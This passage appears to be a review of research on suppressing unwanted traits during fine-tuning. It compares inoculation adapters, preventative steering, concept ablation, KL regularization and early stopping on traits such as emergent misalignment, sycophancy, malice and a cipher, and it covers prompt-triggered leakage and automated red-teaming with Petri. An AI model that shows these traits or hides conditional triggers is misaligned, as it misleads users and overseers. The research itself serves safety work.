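| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0 |

Both methods lose more capitals as they suppress more malice, and the settings that remove nearly all of the malice also remove most of the capitals. The bank of three prompts and steering at strength 2 each remove about 65% of the malice and keep a little over half of the capitals. The results also depend on the training recipe. With Tan and colleagues' recipe, a single inoculation prompt left 10% of the malice and 39% of the capitals.

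With other traits and models, the two methods differ more. When capitals were the undesired trait and Spanish the desired one, steering at strength 1 removed the capitals and left the Spanish score at 95.1, while every prompt bank blocked both traits. With malice and capitals on Llama 3.1 8B, a single prompt reduced malice to 2.5 and kept capitals at 83%, while steering at strength 6 kept capitals at 97% but left malice at 49.1. Neither method is better in general, so a developer would have to test both on their own traits and model.

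Fine-tuning can also be meant to teach knowledge rather than style. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* taught the same Qwen model 1,000 facts from after its original training, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. Training on unfamiliar facts can make a model more willing to invent others, so the researchers used preventative steering to limit hallucination. Without steering, accuracy on the new facts rose from about 6% to 93%. With enough steering to keep hallucination at its original level, accuracy reached 79%, which is about 84% of the gain made without steering, and general knowledge did not suffer. When the researchers instead steered the model away from hallucination after fine-tuning, accuracy on the new facts was only 37%.

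A research fellowship team argued in June 2026 that preventative steering has several advantages over inoculation prompting. On a mixture of Spanish and French mathematics answers, steering suppressed Spanish more than the best inoculation prompt did, and the model mostly answered in French. But the two languages were in separate answers, which makes it easy to keep one and drop the other. On the arithmetic task with agreeable answers, steering also reduced sycophancy more than inoculation did, without reducing ability, but a steering vector derived from less closely matched prompts did worse than inoculation. In the two tests of emergent misalignment, plain training produced misalignment rates of only 1.4% and 2.6% on eight questions, so there was little for either method to suppress.

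### Concept ablation and KL regularization

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Casademunt and colleagues (2025), works in the opposite way to steering. It blocks the model's internal representation of the undesired trait during training instead of strengthening it. Riché and colleagues adapted the method by comparing a model's activations with and without the inoculation adapter. At each of three layers, they found the five main directions in which the activations differed, and a language model judged which of these represented the undesired trait. During fine-tuning, each activation h at those layers becomes

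h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen directions. The formula removes the part of h that lies along them, both when the model makes predictions and when training computes corrections. The task adapter therefore has to fit the data without these directions.

The desired trait should survive if it depends on directions the method doesn't block. If a blocked direction also helps the model write in French, blocking it makes French harder to learn. The method can also fail to suppress the undesired trait if the model can represent that trait another way.

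KL regularization doesn't represent the undesired trait at all. It penalises the model for changing its predictions on neutral text:

loss = task loss + λ × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The KL term measures how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For most set-ups, the researchers used 1,000 neutral examples from No Robots, a general collection of instructions and answers.

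This penalty acts against French and capitals alike, so there is little reason to expect it to separate them.

### The nine set-ups

Riché and colleagues compared the three adapter variants with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, concept ablation and KL regularization on these pairs of traits:

| Desired trait | Undesired trait | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of confidence | Poetic style | Llama 3.1, 8B |
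| Academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice | Llama 3.1, 70B |
| Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice | OLMo 2, 32B |
| French | Capitals | Qwen2.5, 7B |
| French | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice | Qwen2.5, 7B |
| Advertising | Emergent misalignment from extreme-sports advice | Qwen3, 32B |
| French | Cipher | Llama 3.1, 70B |
| Capitals | Hate speech | Qwen2.5, 7B |
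| Capitals | Sycophancy | Gemma 2, 27B base |

For the set-up with French and extreme-sports advice, GPT-4.1 translated existing reckless answers into French. It also wrote harmless French answers for the desired-only reference. To create the inoculation adapter's training data, Qwen3-32B rewrote answers to 5,000 general requests from UltraChat to make them flagrantly misaligned. After training and freezing this adapter, the researchers trained the task adapter for one pass through the reckless French answers. They then removed the inoculation adapter and collected ten answers to each of 48 general questions.

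In this set-up, the plain and gated adapters reduced emergent misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, while keeping a similar amount of French. The complementary-gated variant performed about as well as inoculation prompting on both traits.

The adapters had one advantage over the prompt in this test, because only the models trained with adapters were tested under the system prompt used in training. But the researchers tried three inoculation prompts in each of the four set-ups with emergent misalignment and kept the best result, while they trained only one inoculation adapter per set-up and did not tune it.

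Averaged over all nine set-ups, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Desired trait | Undesired trait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inoculation adapter | Weaker than with inoculation prompting or steering | Strongest suppression in the adapter family |
| Gated adapter | About the same as with steering | More suppression than steering |
| Complementary-gated adapter | About the same as with inoculation prompting or plain training | About as much suppression as steering |

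Concept ablation and KL regularization performed worse than these methods on average. KL regularization did worst, even with the best of three λ values chosen for each set-up. This fits the argument that KL regularization limits generalisation without distinguishing between the traits.

The choice of adapter therefore depends on which error matters more to the developer. A plain adapter makes sense if the undesired trait is dangerous and some loss of French is acceptable, while the gated variants suit a milder trait such as capitals. But the confidence intervals for the averages are wide and results varied a lot between set-ups, so the researchers conclude that the size of any improvement over the best existing methods is uncertain. They also can't yet predict which variant will suit a given dataset before training on it.

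The average also includes the cipher, hate speech and base-model set-ups, which the researchers built because inoculation prompts fail on them. Including them is a fair way to show what adapters can add, but it makes inoculation prompting look worse than it would on traits that a prompt can elicit. The comparison also leaves out stratified inoculation, so a developer with a few hundred desired-only examples can't tell from these results whether an adapter would do better than that method.

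The plain and gated adapters gave answers about as coherent as those of the desired-only reference, or more so, so garbled answers do not explain the suppression by these adapters. The complementary-gated variant's answers were less coherent than the reference's in three set-ups, but no less coherent than those from plain training.

### A cipher that no prompt can elicit

In the cipher set-up, every training answer was written in French and then encoded, so "soleil" became "zwuotx". The desired trait was answering in French, with or without the cipher, and the undesired trait was using the cipher to write coherent answers in any language. The model can't apply this cipher when asked, so an inoculation prompt can't elicit the undesired trait.

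Plain training taught the cipher slowly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this. With all three adapter variants, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training answers contained no unencoded French words.

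This may be possible because the researchers first trained the inoculation adapter on about 48,000 examples of the cipher, so it could do some of the encoding. The task adapter then mainly had to supply the French, which remained when the researchers removed the inoculation adapter. The method requires an extra training run, about as large as the main one, to teach a capability the developer doesn't want.

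Preventative steering also worked on the cipher and on hate speech, although the usual way of building the vector failed. That method keeps only pairs of answers in which one clearly shows the trait and the other doesn't, and no pairs met this requirement. The researchers instead kept the pairs with the largest difference in score. It is unclear why this gave a useful vector for a cipher the model couldn't write.

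Only the three adapter variants even partially suppressed sycophancy in the base model. The researchers had to add a temporary instruction-following adapter while they trained the inoculation adapter. Otherwise, the inoculation adapter would have learned to follow instructions as well as to be sycophantic.

### Can a trait become tied to an adapter?

A task adapter always trains alongside the inoculation adapter, just as a model under uniform inoculation always trains with the same prompt. The task adapter might therefore learn French in a form that works only when the inoculation adapter is present. Riché and colleagues tested for this with their random and unrelated control adapters.

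The random adapters gave about the same result as plain training in every set-up, so an arbitrary frozen adapter doesn't seem to weaken either trait.

The unrelated adapters, such as one for emergent misalignment used while training on capitalised French, weakened both traits on average, but they suppressed the undesired trait significantly less than the real inoculation adapters did. The researchers suggest that the traits may have become conditional on the unrelated adapter. If so, the same effect could partly explain why a plain inoculation adapter weakens the desired trait.

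Random weights may not have this effect because they don't change the model's behaviour coherently. An adapter for misalignment does, so the task adapter may come to rely on its changes. No experiment has tested this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the traits in the data weaken because the unrelated trait overlaps with them.

A developer can't recover a trait that depends on an inoculation adapter by changing the prompt. This is useful when the trait is undesired, like misalignment, but a drawback when it is desired, like French. After inoculation prompting, restoring the training prompt can bring back a hidden desired trait. With an inoculation adapter, the developer would have to reattach the adapter, which would also bring back the undesired trait.

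In Grant and colleagues' experiment, steering with a random vector during training left 98% of the malice that plain training produced, and steering with a sycophancy vector left 95%. Steering does not prevent a trait from becoming tied to the ordinary system prompt used in training. When the researchers changed that prompt at test time, malice fell by 28.5 points in the steered model, from 33.3 to 4.8, but by only 6.7 points in the model trained without steering. A desired trait could depend on the system prompt in the same way, so a retention test should use several system prompts even if the training method doesn't use a prompt to induce the undesired trait.

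### Leakage

Removing the inoculation adapter should also remove any trigger that depends on it. Riché and colleagues checked this in the capitals set-up and the two extreme-sports advice set-ups, using prompts that don't request the undesired trait.

Inoculation prompting caused strong leakage in all three set-ups, while the researchers detected none with the plain adapter. The gated adapter leaked weakly in the set-up with capitals. The complementary-gated variant leaked clearly in that set-up and in the one with French and extreme-sports advice, though much less than inoculation prompting. Gating therefore recovers some of the desired trait but weakens the protection against leakage.

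Some prompts elicit the undesired trait even before fine-tuning. For example, the untrained model used slightly more capitals when the prompt mentioned them. To allow for this, Riché and colleagues define the strength of a trigger as

strength = [U_trained(prompt) − U_trained(neutral)] − [U_untrained(prompt) − U_untrained(neutral)]

where U is the score for the undesired trait. Their main results use raw scores, so readers have to compare each one with the untrained model's score under the same prompt.

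Direct requests for the undesired trait still elicited it after training with any of the adapter variants. They also did so, to a lesser extent, after training on harmless answers that showed only the desired behaviour. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning in general weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An inoculation adapter therefore prevents the trait from being triggered by accident but doesn't make the model safe against someone who asks for it.

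Handwritten prompts can miss unexpected triggers, so the researchers also used Petri, a tool in which one language model searches for prompts that make another behave badly. Petri held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model in the two extreme-sports set-ups. The researchers pooled the 50 most harmful prompts found for each model and tried them all on every model. These prompts did not make the plain or gated adapter models significantly more misaligned than the untrained model. The researchers call this weak evidence that triggers are absent or much reduced. They did not use Petri on the complementary-gated models.

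The fellowship team found that steered models usually showed less of the undesired trait than inoculated models when both were tested with the inoculation prompt. But the steered models had never been trained with that prompt, so this result doesn't show whether steering creates its own triggers.

### Early stopping

A much simpler option is to stop training before the undesired trait appears. This can work if the model learns the desired trait first. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this approach on emergent misalignment from insecure code in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They saved 12 open models at intervals during fine-tuning, then looked for the latest version of each that was not significantly more misaligned than a matching model trained on secure code.

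Misalignment appeared in seven training runs. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, it appeared after the eighth of 40 weight updates, by which time the model had learned 93% of the task. Across the seven runs, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment kept an average of 93% of the task learning. Five runs kept at least 90%, and the other two kept 75% and 87%.

Developers who fine-tune through a company's interface often can't save intermediate versions of the model. Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

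When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. Stopping early never avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task. The researchers attribute this to the close connection between reckless medical advice and the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety. Truthfulness also declined, but usually later, and stopping early avoided this decline in four of six cases while keeping at least 90% of the task.

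These experiments treat insecure code or bad medical advice as the trait to keep, so they mostly test whether a narrow behaviour appears before its broader consequences. But in the capitalised French data, every answer demonstrates both traits from the first update. Early stopping doesn't control which trait the model learns first, so it would help only if the model happened to learn French much faster than capitals. A developer can easily check this by measuring both traits in a few saved versions of the model.
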